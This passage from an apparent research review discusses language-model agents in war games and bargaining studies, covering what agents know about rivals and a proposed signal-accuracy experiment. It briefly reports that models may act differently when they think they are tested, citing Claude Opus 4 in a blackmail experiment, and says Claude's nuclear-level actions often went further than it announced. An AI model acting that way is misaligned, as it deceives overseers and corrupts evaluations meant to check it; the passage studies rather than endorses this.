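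Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with much statistical confidence. Newer versions have replaced all three models. The games also had no real stakes, and models may behave differently when they think they are being tested, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

Other war games suggest that more information about a rival may not always affect a model's choices. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human experts and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. The newer models Payne tested did distinguish between their rivals, and mostly described them correctly, but they didn't always use what they had noticed. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements at low levels of conflict, but at nuclear levels they went further than announced in 60–70%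 of cases. Its rivals had a record of its recent actions that showed this pattern, and they still failed to adjust.

### Varying what agents know

A few experiments vary what agents know about each other, and their results are mixed. In studies by Cosentino and colleagues and by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents that knew more about a partner didn't reliably get better deals. Erdogan and colleagues found that exact knowledge of others' values lowered the joint gains in an auction but usually raised them when two agents traded many kinds of goods.

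Of these, the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues are the most relevant to costly conflict, because they measured the agents' combined gains. But they varied the information that agents received rather than how well agents infer things for themselves. An agent that sees a partner's exact values has a perfect model of those values, whereas one that infers them from conversation has an imperfect model and may not know how imperfect it is. Duclaux and colleagues varied partial information step by step, but they used toy programs instead of language models.

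Many bargaining experiments keep both sides' limits hidden throughout. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), neither agent sees the other's limit or knows whether a deal is possible. The researchers measure how often agents reach a deal, but finding out how many failures come from private information also requires running the game with the limits revealed.

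A direct test could use the earlier bargain in which 30% of Bs are weak. Researchers would give A a signal of B's type and tell A how accurate it was, then vary that accuracy from no better than chance to perfect. They could also vary whether B received a similar signal about A, and whether each side knew what the other had received. For a rational A, the theory predicts fights in 29% of encounters when accuracy is just above 58%, and in 14% when it is 80%.

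Language models might not follow this pattern. An agent that is eager to agree might never risk the higher demand, and one trained for profit might risk it too often. An experiment would need about 110 negotiations at each of the two levels of accuracy, or about 220 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 29% and 14%. That is somewhat more than the 160 in *Mind or Message?* but easily feasible.
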